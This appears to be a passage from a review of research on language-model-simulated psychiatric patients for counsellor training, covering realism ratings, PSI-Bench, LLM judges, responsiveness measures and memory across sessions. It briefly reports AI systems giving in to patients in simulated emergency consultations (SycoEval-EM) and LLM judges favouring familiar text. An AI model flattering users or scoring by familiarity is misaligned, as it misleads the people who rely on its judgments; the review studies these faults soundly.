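Comparing the text with human conversations avoids relying on memory. Cabrera Lozoya and colleagues used a program that counts words in psychological categories to compare their simulated patients' sessions with 89 online counselling chats with human clients. Alice's sessions differed in three of the eight categories related to anxiety, with more words about family and negative emotions and fewer negations such as "no" and "not". Luke's differed in four of the nine categories related to depression, with more words about negative emotions, feelings, health and illness.

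Some of these differences came from the profiles. For example, Luke's profile mentioned an ankle injury, and he kept bringing it up. The shortage of negations in Alice's sessions matters more for training, because human clients sometimes rejected a therapist's suggestions, while the chatbots consistently went along with them. The other categories showed no significant difference, but the researchers planned only enough sessions to detect large differences, so they could easily have missed smaller ones.

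In a larger comparison, *From Medical Records to Diagnostic Dialogues*, Wan, Luo and colleagues (2026) present PsyCoTalk, a dataset of 3,000 simulated diagnostic interviews with patients who have more than one psychiatric disorder. They based 502 patient records on posts by Reddit users who said they had such disorders, then had one language model interview another that played the patient. They report that the interviews resemble real clinical transcripts in length, word distribution and diagnostic reasoning, and that psychiatrists judged them realistic.

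According to *From Medical Records to Diagnostic Dialogues* (2025), the preprint of the same work, five psychiatrists rated 50 of the dialogues under double-blind conditions. They also judged whether two-turn excerpts from PsyCoTalk, two other datasets and a psychiatric hospital were real or AI-generated. Hiding the source makes this a fairer test than the PATIENT-Ψ comparison, but PsyCoTalk's interviews average about 46 turns, and two are too few to reveal a patient who answers every question equally neatly.

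The researchers generated about 5,000 dialogues and kept 3,000 whose final diagnosis was one of the six combinations of disorders they wanted to cover. Although the language models could converse fluently, in early experiments they often contradicted themselves when they had to track four levels of symptom severity. The simulated interviewer therefore recorded each symptom only as present or absent.

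Rizzi, Grecucci and Stella (2026), in *MyMentorLLM*, simulated 2,100 training sessions, some of them spoken, in which language models played the patient, the trainee and the supervisor. The researchers tested whether each patient used more emotion words of a given kind than chance would predict, but no human rated the patients. The depressed patient expressed sadness in all seven combinations of model and medium, and the anxious patient expressed anticipation in all seven and fear in five. A caricature of depression could also pass this test, since it would be full of sad words. The comparison with human sessions was only qualitative. It used English counselling sessions from YouTube, not sorted by diagnosis, while the simulated sessions were in Italian.

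In one spoken version, the model processed and produced speech directly, without converting it to text. The simulated supervisor gave the trainee in this version an average of 30 out of 66 for therapy skills, close to the 31 for a large sample of human clinicians. Trainees in the other versions averaged between 41 and 56. The score measures the trainee, and a different model did the marking in the direct-speech version, so the result doesn't show that speaking makes a simulated patient more realistic.

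### Faults that appear only across many patients

Averaging realism ratings of individual simulated patients does not measure whether the patients vary as real clients do. Suppose three in ten real clients reject a suggestion during a session, but simulated patients never do. An expert who meets two simulated patients has no reason to notice, because two real clients would both accept every suggestion 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). Fifty real clients in a row would do so about once in 55 million times (0.7⁵⁰), but if each of fifty simulated patients is rated 4 out of 5 for realism, the average is still 4.

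The simulated patients in Herschbach's study had a fault of this kind. Each student met only one patient, so an exaggerated symptom would have looked like part of the case. The experts collected 34 misleading answers from different chats, and 33 of them made the depression look worse than the script intended. The tendency was strongest in mild cases. A student who practised with many such patients could come to expect mild depression to look more severe than it is.

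PsyCoTalk's patient records have a different imbalance, in age. The most common age group is 20 to 24, compared with 30 to 34 in real records, probably because Reddit users are young. A psychiatrist reading one record about a 22-year-old would see nothing wrong with it. Researchers can find such faults only by comparing groups of simulated patients with groups of real ones, as PSI-Bench does.

### When a language model is the judge

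Expert ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers often ask a language model to score the conversations instead. Wang and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, using the same questions about realism that the experts had answered. The experts gave PATIENT-Ψ an average of 4.10 out of 5, while GPT-4 gave it 3.53 and Llama 3 gave it 3.06. Both models also rated the plain GPT-4 patient as more realistic than PATIENT-Ψ, the reverse of the experts' ranking.

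GPT-4 and Llama 3 may both have made this mistake because the plain patient's clear, direct answers were more familiar, as they were probably closer to the prose these models usually produce. Language models also tend to favour their own writing, but that explains the mistake less well, because GPT-4 wrote both patients' lines and Llama 3 made the same mistake. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI dental hygiene coach, cites research linking this preference to how familiar the text is to the judge, whichever model wrote it. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 understands the theory of therapy but is poor at judging how a patient would talk.

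GPT-4 did better at matching conversations to belief diagrams. For parts of the diagram such as the situation and the coping strategy, it picked the right entry out of five between 84% and 97% of the time. The wrong options came from randomly chosen cases, which probably made matching easier, but the task also had a definite answer.

Other medical studies show a similar split between facts and broader judgments. In *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026), an LLM judge agreed with human annotators on the medical content of simulated conversations with an F1 of 0.93. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) cites a mental health study in which an LLM judge agreed very little with human raters, perhaps because the study used a ten-point scale and overly broad criteria.

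A judge that does well on average may still never use one of its categories. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested whether AI systems gave in to patients in simulated emergency consultations. A panel of three LLM judges agreed almost perfectly with two physicians on when a system had given in. But one physician classed 5 of the 95 conversations as avoidance and the other classed 10, while the panel never used that label. Evasive answers are easy to overlook because they make so little explicit, and so are the answers of a guarded patient.

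Rueda and colleagues used automated scoring for most of their evaluation. A simulated psychiatrist interviewed the simulated patient in 227 invented cases of major depression, and software that uses language models as judges scored the conversations from 0 to 1. The patient scored 0.99 for role adherence, 0.99 for medical faithfulness and 0.42 for professionalism.

The low score for professionalism may not be a fault, because it measured professional tone, and few depressed patients speak that way. The high scores are also less impressive than they look, because a simulated patient can stay in its role and still fail to convey distress, as the residents' rating of 2.78 out of 5 suggests.

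### What realism has meant so far

In most of these studies, "realistic" means that clinicians or students found the patient believable after a single conversation, or after two short ones with different patients. The evidence is strongest for recognisable symptoms and a coherent story. It is weaker for distress, rapport and resistance, which are harder to convey in text and which models trained to be helpful may tend to tone down. None of the raters saw the same patient at a second appointment, so their ratings don't show whether the patient would remember the first one or change as real patients do.

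## How a simulated conversation differs from a human one

Two large studies from 2026 compare collections of simulated conversations with human ones. PSI-Bench, which Hoang and colleagues released in April, measures how long and varied the patient's replies are, how depressed they sound, and how quickly the patient improves. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey*, by Gong, Huang and colleagues (November), examines the exchange between patient and counsellor, including whether patients react to what the counsellor does.

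Recordings of real therapy are private, so both teams use substitutes. Of the 1,398 human conversations in PSI-Bench, 923 come from ESConv, a collection of online chats in which one person describes a personal difficulty to a crowdworker trained in emotional support. The rest are 308 counselling transcripts and 167 conversations from AnnoMI, a set of demonstrations performed for training videos. Gong and colleagues use 1,300 ESConv chats as their only fully human reference. The two studies therefore mostly compare simulated patients with people typing to a peer supporter, which may not be how patients talk in a clinic.

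### Length and wording

Hoang and colleagues took a patient profile from each human conversation and had seven language models each play that patient, once using PATIENT-Ψ's design and once using Roleplay-doh's. Another language model played the counsellor, and each conversation ran for up to 16 patient messages. This gave 14 combinations of model and design to compare with the human conversations.

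The human messages average 18 words. The simulated averages run from 64 to 319. PSI-Bench turns the gap into a score:

length score = 100 × exp(−|log(simulated words / human words)|)

Simulated replies twice as long as human ones score 100 × exp(−0.69) = 50, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. Replies half as long also score 50, because only the size of the error counts. The least wordy combination, at 64 words a message, scores 29, and the wordiest, at 319, scores 6. PSI-Bench averages this score with one calculated the same way for words per sentence, where people average 9 and the simulated patients 15 to 28.

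Simulated speech can seem too long or too short, depending on the human conversation it is compared with. *How Real Are Synthetic Therapy Conversations?* (BN, Mattioli and colleagues, 2025) compared 200 recorded sessions of prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder in which clients recount the trauma in detail, with 200 sessions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Turns averaged 69 words in the recordings and 23 in the synthetic sessions. Clients in spoken therapy sometimes talk at length without interruption, which people rarely do in a text chat. Shortening a simulated patient's replies to do well on PSI-Bench could therefore make the patient less like clients in spoken therapy.

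PSI-Bench measures how varied a patient's vocabulary is by counting how many words go by, on average, before repetition lowers the share of different words to 72%. Human patients average 66 words. The simulated average is higher in 13 of the 14 combinations, reaching as high as 118, although earlier research found that depressed people tend to repeat words and ideas.

Hoang and colleagues measure depressive wording by counting absolutist words such as "always" and "never", words associated with low mood, and hesitations such as "um". At least one of these markers appears in 34% of human messages and in 50% to 93% of simulated ones. However, people use 24 markers per 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), while simulated patients use 6 to 22.

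Message length explains much of the first difference. An 18-word message contains about 0.4 markers at the human rate, while a 100-word message contains about 1.2 even at half that rate. Long messages will therefore usually include a marker even if the patient uses markers sparingly. The lower density is better but imperfect evidence of a difference in wording. The list of depressive words includes "close", "leave" and "jump", which have many uses unrelated to depression. Hesitations make up almost half of the human markers, partly because the reference includes transcribed speech.

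### Better by the fourth message

A language model sorted every patient message into one of four categories to track the patient's progress. In the "problem" stage, the patient is stuck and tells their story without much reflection. In "transition", the patient has begun to reflect, and in "change", the patient has reached a new understanding or is making plans. Everything else, such as small talk, is "filler".

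Over 40% of the human patients were still in the problem stage at each of the first 16 turns, while the simulated patients had mostly left it by about the third. The simulated patients' tone started out negative and turned positive from about the fourth message. Human tone was more mixed, with 30% to 50% of patients sounding neutral at any given turn. Simulated patients almost never sent a neutral message after the first turn, so a counsellor practising with them would rarely have to respond to a reply like "yeah, I guess".

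The counsellor may have contributed to this speed. Hoang and colleagues print one conversation in which the counsellor's second message asks the patient to picture "a small step toward feeling more grounded". A patient who answers has already started on solutions. The researchers got much the same results with a counsellor model trained on therapists' preferences, so the pattern isn't specific to one model. But they did not try a human counsellor, who might have let the patient stay with the problem for longer.

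PSI-Bench averages its five measures into an overall score out of 100. The best combination of model and design, the small Llama 3.1 8B in PATIENT-Ψ's design, scored 62. The worst, the much larger gpt-oss-120b in Roleplay-doh's design, scored 33. PATIENT-Ψ's design scored higher than Roleplay-doh's with six of the seven models and practically the same with the seventh. Larger models were not reliably more realistic, perhaps because they write longer and more self-aware replies.

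Twenty mental health professionals then compared pairs of simulated conversations and chose the more realistic one. Their majority choice matched PSI-Bench's ranking in 92% of pairs (κ = 0.82, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Hoang and colleagues used only pairs at least four places apart in the ranking, which made the task easier. The professionals agreed with one another much less (κ = 0.43).

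The professionals also read only the first three patient messages of each conversation. That is enough to notice a 300-word reply but not to judge how fast someone improves over 16 messages, so the 0.82 supports PSI-Bench's measures of length and style more than its measures of progress. The progress measures get better support from a separate task, in which the professionals sorted single messages into the four categories themselves. Their majority label matched the model's 80% of the time.

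### The same ending by another route

A simulated patient can seem better at the end of a chat because the counsellor said something useful, or because the model's instructions called for a hopeful ending. Gong and colleagues use the term process fidelity for whether a conversation reaches its ending through the steps found in human conversations, not only whether the ending is plausible. BN and colleagues give an example from the therapist's side, in which a synthetic therapist interrupts a client's account of the trauma to say, "That's a really powerful insight." The remark sounds warm, but the treatment depends on the client continuing the account.

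Gong and colleagues compared ten datasets. They had GPT-5.6 Luna, a language model from OpenAI, label each patient message with one of 38 emotions, and converted the emotions to a distress score from 0 to 1. Two other language models chose the same emotion for about two thirds of a sample of messages. That checks whether the models agree, but they could all be wrong in the same way.

Several of the datasets come from other teams. In CACTUS, one model generated both sides of each conversation. SimPsyDial used two models exchanging messages, and PsyChain used several models working together. Gong and colleagues added their own crisis chats, some generated by two models exchanging messages and some by one model in a single pass.

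| Conversations | Positive at the end | Tone never changes |
|---|---|---|
| ESConv (people) | 67% | 1% |
| CACTUS | 78% | 4% |
| SimPsyDial | 84% | 2% |
| PsyChain | 88% | under 1% |
| Single-pass crisis chats | 61% | under 1% |
| Two-model crisis chats, first runs | 7% | 57% |
| Two-model crisis chats, later runs | 20% | 44% |

The bottom rows seem to contradict PSI-Bench, where simulated patients improve too fast. The models' instructions explain this better than the human references do, since most of PSI-Bench's human conversations also come from ESConv. In CACTUS, the model is told from the start which healthier thought the client should arrive at. Late in each SimPsyDial conversation, the counsellor asks the patient to summarise what has improved. In the two-model crisis chats, by contrast, the patient is instructed to doubt suggestions and stay with the emotion, and the counsellor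 to avoid early advice.

Gong and colleagues adapted their patient instructions from Roleplay-doh and a later study by the same group. In PSI-Bench, Roleplay-doh's patients improved too quickly. With new wording, a person in crisis and a more restrained counsellor, patients based on the adapted instructions hardly improved. The model also mattered. Among the single-pass chats, distress fell about twice as much when GPT-4o wrote them as when the other models did. Simulated patients can therefore improve too quickly or too little, depending on what developers ask for.

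Some of the stuck conversations also ran too long, because the two models often continued past a natural stopping point until the program cut them off. Occasionally, the model playing the patient drifted into the counsellor's role.

Other developers have tried to correct the opposite fault, in which the client is so cooperative that superficial empathy seems to work. *When Clients Stop Following* (2026) calls this "counselor-following". *PatientAct* (2026), a simulator built to resist more and disclose at a less even pace, scored 0.67 rating points higher than the best competing simulator for the quality of resistance and 0.50 higher for the pacing of disclosure. The therapist in that test was not allowed to teach techniques or push for a resolution, so the patient had less to go along with than it did with PSI-Bench's counsellor.

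### Whether the patient reacts

Matching the human rate of happy endings would not make a patient responsive. If Nadia cheers up in the tenth message whether the trainee has listened to her or lectured her, the trainee learns nothing about listening. To measure responsiveness, Gong and colleagues take each patient message, the counsellor's reply and the patient's next message, and calculate conditional mutual information:

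I(S; Y | X) = Σ p(x, s, y) × log₂ [ p(y | x, s) / p(y | x) ]

X is the patient's current distress (low, medium or high), S is the counsellor's move (one of eight, such as a question, reassurance or a suggestion), and Y is the patient's distress in the next message. The fraction is the probability of Y given both X and S, divided by the probability of Y given X alone. The sum, measured in bits, weights the logarithm of each fraction by how often that combination of X, S and Y occurs. If the move makes no difference, every fraction is 1, so its logarithm and the total are 0.

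The values are small even in human conversations. In a simplified example, suppose all patients are in high distress, half of them feel better by their next message, and counsellors use reassurance and advice equally often. If 62% feel better after reassurance and 38% after advice, the counsellor's move carries about 0.04 bits of information about whether the patient will feel better. If the figures are 55% and 45%, it carries only 0.007 bits.

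Timing alone can link a counsellor's moves to changes in the patient, even when the patient isn't reacting to them. Counsellors tend to ask questions early and make suggestions late, so a simulated patient instructed to brighten up in the second half will seem to respond well to suggestions even if it ignores them. Gong and colleagues correct for this by shuffling the counsellor's moves among moments when the patient was equally distressed and the conversation was in the same fifth of its length. They recalculate the measure after each shuffle and subtract the average of these results from the original value. This removes the part of the link that timing can explain, along with an upward bias from limited data. Any remaining link shows only that the move predicts the patient's reaction, not that it causes it.

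In ESConv the adjusted value is 0.039 bits. It is significantly lower in six of the eight groups of synthetic conversations, and falls to about 0.004 in PsyChain and the two-model crisis chats. When the calculation uses the counsellor's emotion instead of the move, the value is 0.019 bits in ESConv and below 0.010 in every synthetic group.

CACTUS (0.040 bits) and PsychEval (0.034 bits), a set of sessions that GPT-5 wrote from published case reports, match the human value for moves. Gong and colleagues attribute this to one model writing both sides from a plan, so that the patient's reactions are scripted. The plan probably matters most, because one model also wrote both sides of the single-pass crisis chats, which scored only 0.009 and 0.014 bits. Such scripts are of little use for judging a live simulated patient, because the trainee's side of the conversation can't be planned in advance.

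Human performers speak both parts in AnnoMI, yet its value for moves is 0.012 bits, below CACTUS and close to the better single-pass chats, so a low value does not show that a machine produced the conversation. ESConv's value may be unusually high, since its peer supporters talk about their own experiences in 12% of their turns, which professional norms discourage. With only one collection of unscripted human chats, Gong and colleagues cannot tell how much of the gap comes from the language models and how much from the kind of conversation.

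A simulated patient can also change what the counsellor does. *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training* (2026) found that simulated clients set out their problems sooner and in better order than people playing clients. Counsellors responded by reflecting the facts back. They guided the conversation more actively with human role-players, who took longer to work out what the problem was. The people were only playing clients, so the study doesn't show what counsellors would do with real ones.

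### What better instructions changed

If simulated patients fail to react because the prompt doesn't tell them to, a better prompt should fix the problem. Gong and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o writing both sides of the conversation. For each fault, they generated 100 conversations with the original prompt and 100 with an added instruction. For recovery, they instructed the model not to have patients improve merely because the conversation was nearing its end. In another instruction, they told it to base the patient's next emotional state on the emotional quality of the counsellor's last message.

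They then repeated the tests with three newer models. In the table, the start of recovery is the point in the conversation, from 0 to 1, where the patient's distress first falls to 0.33 or below.

| Model | Start of recovery (people: 0.56) | Link between move and reaction, in bits (people: 0.039) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 → 0.38 | 0.007 → 0.013 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.59 → 0.43 | 0.010 → 0.009 |
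| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.42 → 0.44 | 0.009 → 0.012 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.52 → 0.49 | 0.011 → 0.008 |

With GPT-4o, the instruction moved the start of recovery less than halfway to the human value. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the start was already close to that value, and the instruction moved it further away. In all four models, the instruction made the share of the fall in distress that came late in the chat more realistic. In ESConv, about half of the total fall comes in the last fifth of the chat. With GPT-6.1 Sol, that share was 81% without the instruction and 63% with it.

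Responsiveness barely improved in the newer models. In the simplified example, GPT-4o's improvement is equivalent to going from 55% against 45% to 57% against 43%, compared with 62% against 38% for people. Each newer model closed less than 15% of the gap, both for the counsellor's moves and for the counsellor's emotion. The average fall in distress after a counsellor's turn stayed between 0.009 and 0.012 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.041 in ESConv.

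These trials don't rule out a fix. The added instruction mentioned the tone of the counsellor's message but not the kind of move, and a single model wrote every conversation in one pass. None of the ten datasets comes from a design like PUPPET, in which expert-written rules change the patient's state after each therapist action. Those rules would make the patient react to the therapist, but researchers would still have to check whether it reacts to the same things as people do, and as strongly.

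### Many patients, similar conversations

Simulated conversations in the same collection can also be too similar to one another. In *Feel the Difference?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compiled RealCBT, a set of 76 filmed cognitive behavioural therapy sessions from video-sharing sites. They describe the sessions as authentic, but "CBT role play" was one of their search terms, so some of the clients may be acting. The sessions average 16 minutes, and 91% of the clients have a positive attitude to the session, so the set contains little of the resistance that simulated patients are said to lack.

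The researchers compared 58 of these filmed sessions with ten samples of synthetic CACTUS conversations about the same kinds of problem. A program moved through each conversation ten words at a time and looked up ratings of how pleasant, intense and in control the words sounded. With both speakers counted together, intensity varied more in the filmed sessions. For clients alone, the difference was less consistent, and pleasantness, if anything, varied more among the synthetic clients.

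The clearest difference between synthetic and human clients was how quickly they recovered from an emotional swing. Synthetic clients returned to their usual level of pleasantness about a fifth faster, and they were faster in all ten samples. However, pleasantness was measured by looking up single words, so "not happy" can count as happy. PSI-Bench found similarly fast recovery over whole conversations.

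Wang, Zhang and colleagues also correlated how pleasantness rose and fell over the session in pairs of clients. The average correlation was 0.02 for two filmed clients, 0.22 for two synthetic clients and 0.01 for mixed pairs. Even a perfect simulator would score close to zero in mixed pairs, because filmed clients don't follow each other's emotional courses either. The 0.01 is therefore weak support for the researchers' conclusion that synthetic clients fail to follow real emotional courses. The 0.22 is better evidence of a fault, because it suggests that synthetic clients partly follow the same course as one another.

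Gong and colleagues found the same lack of variety by comparing the distress curves of whole conversations. The average distance between two curves was 1.08 in ESConv, 0.91 in CACTUS and 0.58 in the first two-model crisis chats. They then sorted the curves into five typical courses, such as early resolution or late recovery. The most common course covered 30% of the ESConv chats, while 93% of the first two-model chats followed a single course, in which high distress never resolved. Generating more chats in the same way would mostly repeat that course with different details.

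In PSI-Bench, the vocabulary measure has a standard deviation of 24 among human patients and 7 to 10 among simulated ones. Some of the extra spread among humans is probably noise because they write less, so the comparison needs a correction for length. The measure averages over stretches of text, and 16 human messages of 18 words come to about 290 words, enough for four or five stretches. Even the least wordy simulated patients produce about 1,000 words in 16 messages, which gives a steadier average.

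This objection applies less to the therapy recordings because they are long. Average turn length varied more across the recorded sessions (standard deviation of 27 words, or 39% of the mean) than across the synthetic ones (1.7 words, or 8%).

The content of the profile also affects how much simulated patients vary. In *The Average Patient*, researchers asked simulated patients a fixed set of interview questions about the nine PHQ-9 symptoms, and language models scored the transcripts. When the profile gave only a severity, such as "moderate", 97.5% to 100% of patients seemed to have all eight symptoms other than suicidal thoughts, compared with 49% to 85% of real respondents with the same total scores. Five graduate students who read 14 of these interviews without knowing the profiles also found all eight symptoms in every one.

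The researchers then gave the models real people's item-by-item answers as private background. The resulting simulated patients varied 2.9 to 4.6 times as much as those given only a severity level, and showed half to two thirds of the variety found among the real people. Some of the remaining variety was lost because the models exaggerated mild symptoms. When a profile said a symptom occurred on "several days", the student raters judged it to be more frequent than that in 75% of cases.

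Nadia scored zero on the PHQ-9 items for changes in appetite and for slowed or restless movement. A model told only that she is moderately depressed would probably report both problems. Given her answers, the model can say that her appetite is normal, but it may still make her occasional feelings of worthlessness sound like a daily problem.

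## Carrying a patient's history from one session to the next

Nadia's item-by-item answers cover two weeks of her life. A trainee who sees her again a month later will want to know whether she has spoken to her sister and whether last time's suggestion helped. A profile written before the first session doesn't contain this information, but a language model will usually answer anyway. *AnnaAgent* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a counsellor asks a simulated client how the previous session's advice worked out. The client has no record of that session, and its reply fits the topic but gets the facts wrong.

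### Why one prompt is not enough

The obvious way to carry a history forward is to put every earlier transcript into the prompt. *Synthesis and Evaluation of Long-term History-aware Medical Dialogue* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a study in general medicine, gives each invented patient 15 to 20 consultations, or about 50,000 tokens in all. Many current models can read that much text, but this is expensive, and models that write a long history in one go tend to contradict themselves and mix visits up. The researchers therefore generate each visit from a prompt containing only that visit's facts, then put the visits in date order. This keeps the visits separate but leaves the patient with little to say about the previous visit.

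*Psychological Counseling Cannot Be Achieved Overnight* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MusPsy, a dataset of counselling over several sessions. Sessions written all at once were shallow, and sessions written separately repeated themselves and barely connected. As a compromise, a language model first sketches all of a client's sessions together, in three or four turns each, and then expands each sketch into a full conversation. The clients and the goals of each session come from published case reports, and each client has 6.17 sessions on average. This method suits a dataset, where one model writes both speakers' lines, but it doesn't help a simulated patient talk with a live trainee, whose questions can't be sketched in advance.

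A patient's character can also fade. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites an experiment in which models departed significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation, perhaps because instructions have less influence as the text after them grows. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), characters instructed to be cold became warmer over 100 turns and sarcastic ones became less hostile, both moving toward the model's default manner. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports that larger models still drift, though less, and that characters fade faster in conversations focused on a task. These experiments weren't about psychiatric patients, but a guarded or irritable patient is far from a friendly default and so has more room to drift. Starting each session with a fresh prompt should interrupt the drift, unless the notes carried over from the last session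 already describe Nadia as friendlier.

Notes and fresh prompts don't determine how Nadia will feel at the next session, so some developers decide that in advance. Li and colleagues do this in LongCounsel-8 with their real quarterly scores. Their procedure, which *EmoTrack* (2026) also describes, converts each total into scores for individual symptoms, then rewrites those as private cues about daily life for the simulated client. The prompts give the order of the five sessions but don't mention that they are three months apart.

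After each session, the simulated clients in LongCounsel-8 fill in the PHQ-8, and their totals differ from the preset ones by only 0.3 to 0.5 points on average. But the simulator that plays the clients also fills in the questionnaire, using the same cues, so the agreement shows that it follows those cues. Li and colleagues acknowledge that real clients with the same scores may talk differently.

### One cancelled lunch in three sessions

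Suppose Nadia's sister cancels Sunday lunch shortly before the first session. The scores below are Nadia's monthly totals from earlier, and the lines are invented.

| Session | PHQ-9 | What Nadia says |
|---|---|---|
| First | 14 | "My sister was coming on Sunday, then she couldn't. It's fine." |
| A month later | 15 | "We haven't really spoken since she cancelled. I should answer her." |
| Two months later | 11 | "She rang. Her boy had been ill that weekend. I'd been so sure she'd had enough of me." |

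Some facts have to stay fixed, such as that Nadia's sister cancelled the lunch before the first session. Other things have to change. The lunch was last Sunday at first and is later two months ago, Nadia comes to see it differently, and the sisters start talking again, which a fourth session would have to take into account. Nadia may forget the date, what the trainee suggested, and her own wording, which most people could not repeat exactly after two months.

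Nadia first mentions the nephew in the third session, but this isn't an error, because nothing she said earlier rules him out. It would be an error if she claimed she had already told the trainee about him.

Information from earlier sessions can also obscure a patient's current state. Li and colleagues tested programs that estimate depression from transcripts, with and without access to the earlier sessions. When clients improved by about seven points, one program estimated an improvement of 2.3 points from the current session alone, but only 0.4 points when it also read the earlier ones. Another program's estimated improvement fell from 3.4 to 1.2 points. Estimates of worsening shrank much less. Old descriptions of symptoms probably keep the depression estimate high after the client has recovered. The study tested assessment programs, but a simulated patient that rereads its worst session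 before every reply might similarly keep showing old symptoms.

### AnnaAgent's three kinds of memory

AnnaAgent divides the patient's memory by age. Real-time memory is the current conversation, short-term memory covers the time since the last session, and long-term memory holds the earlier sessions. A session with Nadia would run as follows:

1. The program picks a recent life event at random from a collection, matching it to her age, gender, job and relationship status.
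2. The language model, playing Nadia, fills in self-report questionnaires. The program summarises the changes in her condition and adds them, with the event, to the prompt as short-term memory.
3. A trained model writes a chain of complaints for the session, which represents her changing understanding of what is wrong. Nadia might go from "I can't sleep" to "I take every extra shift" and then to "I don't want to be at home".
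4. Before each reply, another trained model predicts her next emotion. The program then shifts it at random, usually to a similar one.
5. After each exchange, one component decides whether she moves to the next complaint. Another checks whether the conversation has touched on an earlier session and, if so, fetches the relevant passages and questionnaire answers from long-term memory.

In step 2, the language model determines whether Nadia has improved since last month, with no data on real patients' recovery to constrain her answers. The models in steps 3 and 4 were trained on human conversations, but these were single diagnostic interviews for depression from D4, a Chinese dataset. Such interviews can show how a person's emotions change within an hour, but not how the person has changed a month later.

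AnnaAgent's developers measured how closely the simulated patient's lines resembled those of human interviewees, using a score that compares the meaning of words. With three counsellor models and two datasets, AnnaAgent beat three simpler simulators in five of six comparisons, by 0.003 to 0.079 on a scale where identical text scores 1. Removing the patient's changing emotions and complaints lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.61 on D4 and from 0.49 to 0.44 on an English dataset. Because the test compares only wording, a simulated patient with no memory could do well on it.

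AnnaAgent's developers tested the patient's memory separately. They asked it set questions about the previous session, and GPT-4o marked the answers from 1 to 5. As expected, the marks fell significantly when they switched off long-term memory, since only the full version could look up the answers. The "previous sessions" also came from the two datasets of single interviews, supplemented with reports by GPT-4o-mini. The test therefore shows that AnnaAgent can retrieve stored information from its own file, but there was no real second session to compare it with.

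A retrieval system like this also makes Nadia's forgetting unusual, because her memory of the lunch never becomes vaguer. If the component in step 5 detects that the trainee is asking about the lunch, she gets the exact passage, and otherwise she gets nothing.

*PatientAct*, which presents a competing simulator, reports blind ratings of AnnaAgent by people with a background in psychology. AnnaAgent averaged 3.37 out of 5 for behavioural realism, against 3.52 for PATIENT-Ψ, whose profile never changes. It also scored lower on coherence, pacing of disclosure and emotional authenticity, and slightly higher on resistance (3.08 against 3.02). The gaps are small, and each conversation was a single session of 15 turns, so the ratings don't measure the benefit of memory between sessions. But AnnaAgent's changing emotions and complaints were active, and they didn't make up for its thinner profile.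 *PatientAct* also notes that current simulators run out of new material within 10 to 15 turns, which is a more basic obstacle to simulating a course of ten sessions.

### DEPROFILE's dated memories

AnnaAgent picks one recent event from a list. In *Synthetic or Authentic?*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) wanted a longer past, taken from people's lives. For each patient, their system, DEPROFILE, combines symptoms from the D4 interviews, a way of talking from the counselling chats of 300 clients, and life events from the posts of Twitter users with depression.

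The program first pairs an interview with a counselling client if their age group, gender, work and marital status agree and none of their symptoms conflict. This produced 3,258 profiles. It then looks for Twitter users with the same background and a similar personality, and compares symptoms:

symptom match = symptoms found in both / all symptoms in the Twitter user's posts

The symptom match has to exceed 0.8. The formula penalises a Twitter user for extra symptoms but not for missing ones. If someone's posts mention only poor sleep and low mood, they match Nadia perfectly, although she reported five other problems on the PHQ-9. On average, 88 Twitter histories qualified for each profile. The rule may not have worked as described, because the only complete example the DEPROFILE team published has a symptom match of 0.67.

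Next, a component called the Chain-of-Change agent turns the posts into memories:

- It discards posts about other people or about the distant past.
- It reduces each remaining post to a short record, such as who did what and with what effect, and links the records in order of time.
- It groups them into periods of, for example, seven days and writes a card for each period from a fixed template.

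A card for Nadia might read "14 days ago: sister cancelled lunch; slept badly". The prompt tells her to mention only events on the cards, to say when they happened, and to blame one thing on another only if the cards support both. These are sensible rules against invented memories, but a patient who dates every event sounds less like a patient. The cards also have no place to record how Nadia's view of the cancelled lunch changes.

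Each simulated patient also combines details from three different people. Six clinical researchers checked 30 profiles and found no fundamental contradictions between events and symptoms. But a profile can pass this check even if its events and symptoms are unrelated. For example, a breakup and insomnia don't contradict each other, even if the insomnia comes from someone who never had a breakup. The team assumes that events and symptoms are related in similar ways in similar people. If they aren't, the patient's history pairs real events with the wrong symptoms.

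DEPROFILE's evaluation tests the patient's memory only within one interview. The questions cover what happened three months ago, what happened in the month in between, and how the last week has been. When the team added the cards to an otherwise complete prompt, GPT-5's rating of the richness of the patient's life events rose from 4.57 to 4.86 out of 5. Part of this gain reflects the instructions for the patient to give explicit times and for GPT-5 to reward them. Ratings for consistency with the patient's symptoms and personality fell slightly.

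Psychiatric experts who didn't know which system they were rating gave DEPROFILE 3.73 overall, compared with 2.73 for PATIENT-Ψ and 3.39 for a version with symptoms but no cards or sample dialogues. On life events, its lead over PATIENT-Ψ was small (3.49 against 3.33). DEPROFILE's score for symptom consistency is 3.86 in the results table but 3.56 in the text, so it is unclear whether it did better than the simpler version, which scored 3.75.

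DEPROFILE states that the cards suppress invented memories, but it reports no count of invented events with and without them. The evaluation also includes no second interview with the patient, so it doesn't test whether the patient would tell the same story twice.

### Psy-Chronicle's semester

Much of the research on repeated sessions tests the memory of the counsellor or assistant. MusPsy stores a counsellor's notes, and *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) examines when an assistant with memory gives advice after a user's crisis. *Psy-Chronicle* (Gou, 2026) also tests the counsellor, but its simulated client has a life that continues between sessions.

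The clients are 100 invented students at Chinese universities. Before any conversation, the program sets how many events each student will have in a 16-week semester and the general course of their stress, for example a mid-semester peak followed by relief. A language model then writes 10 to 15 events, each with a week, a stress level from 1 to 10, a psychological effect and a list of the earlier events it depends on. Nine in ten events depend on at least one other. Each event leads to one counselling session, for a total of 1,248. After each session, the program saves a summary that both student and counsellor can read the next time, so the two never remember a session differently, although real people might.

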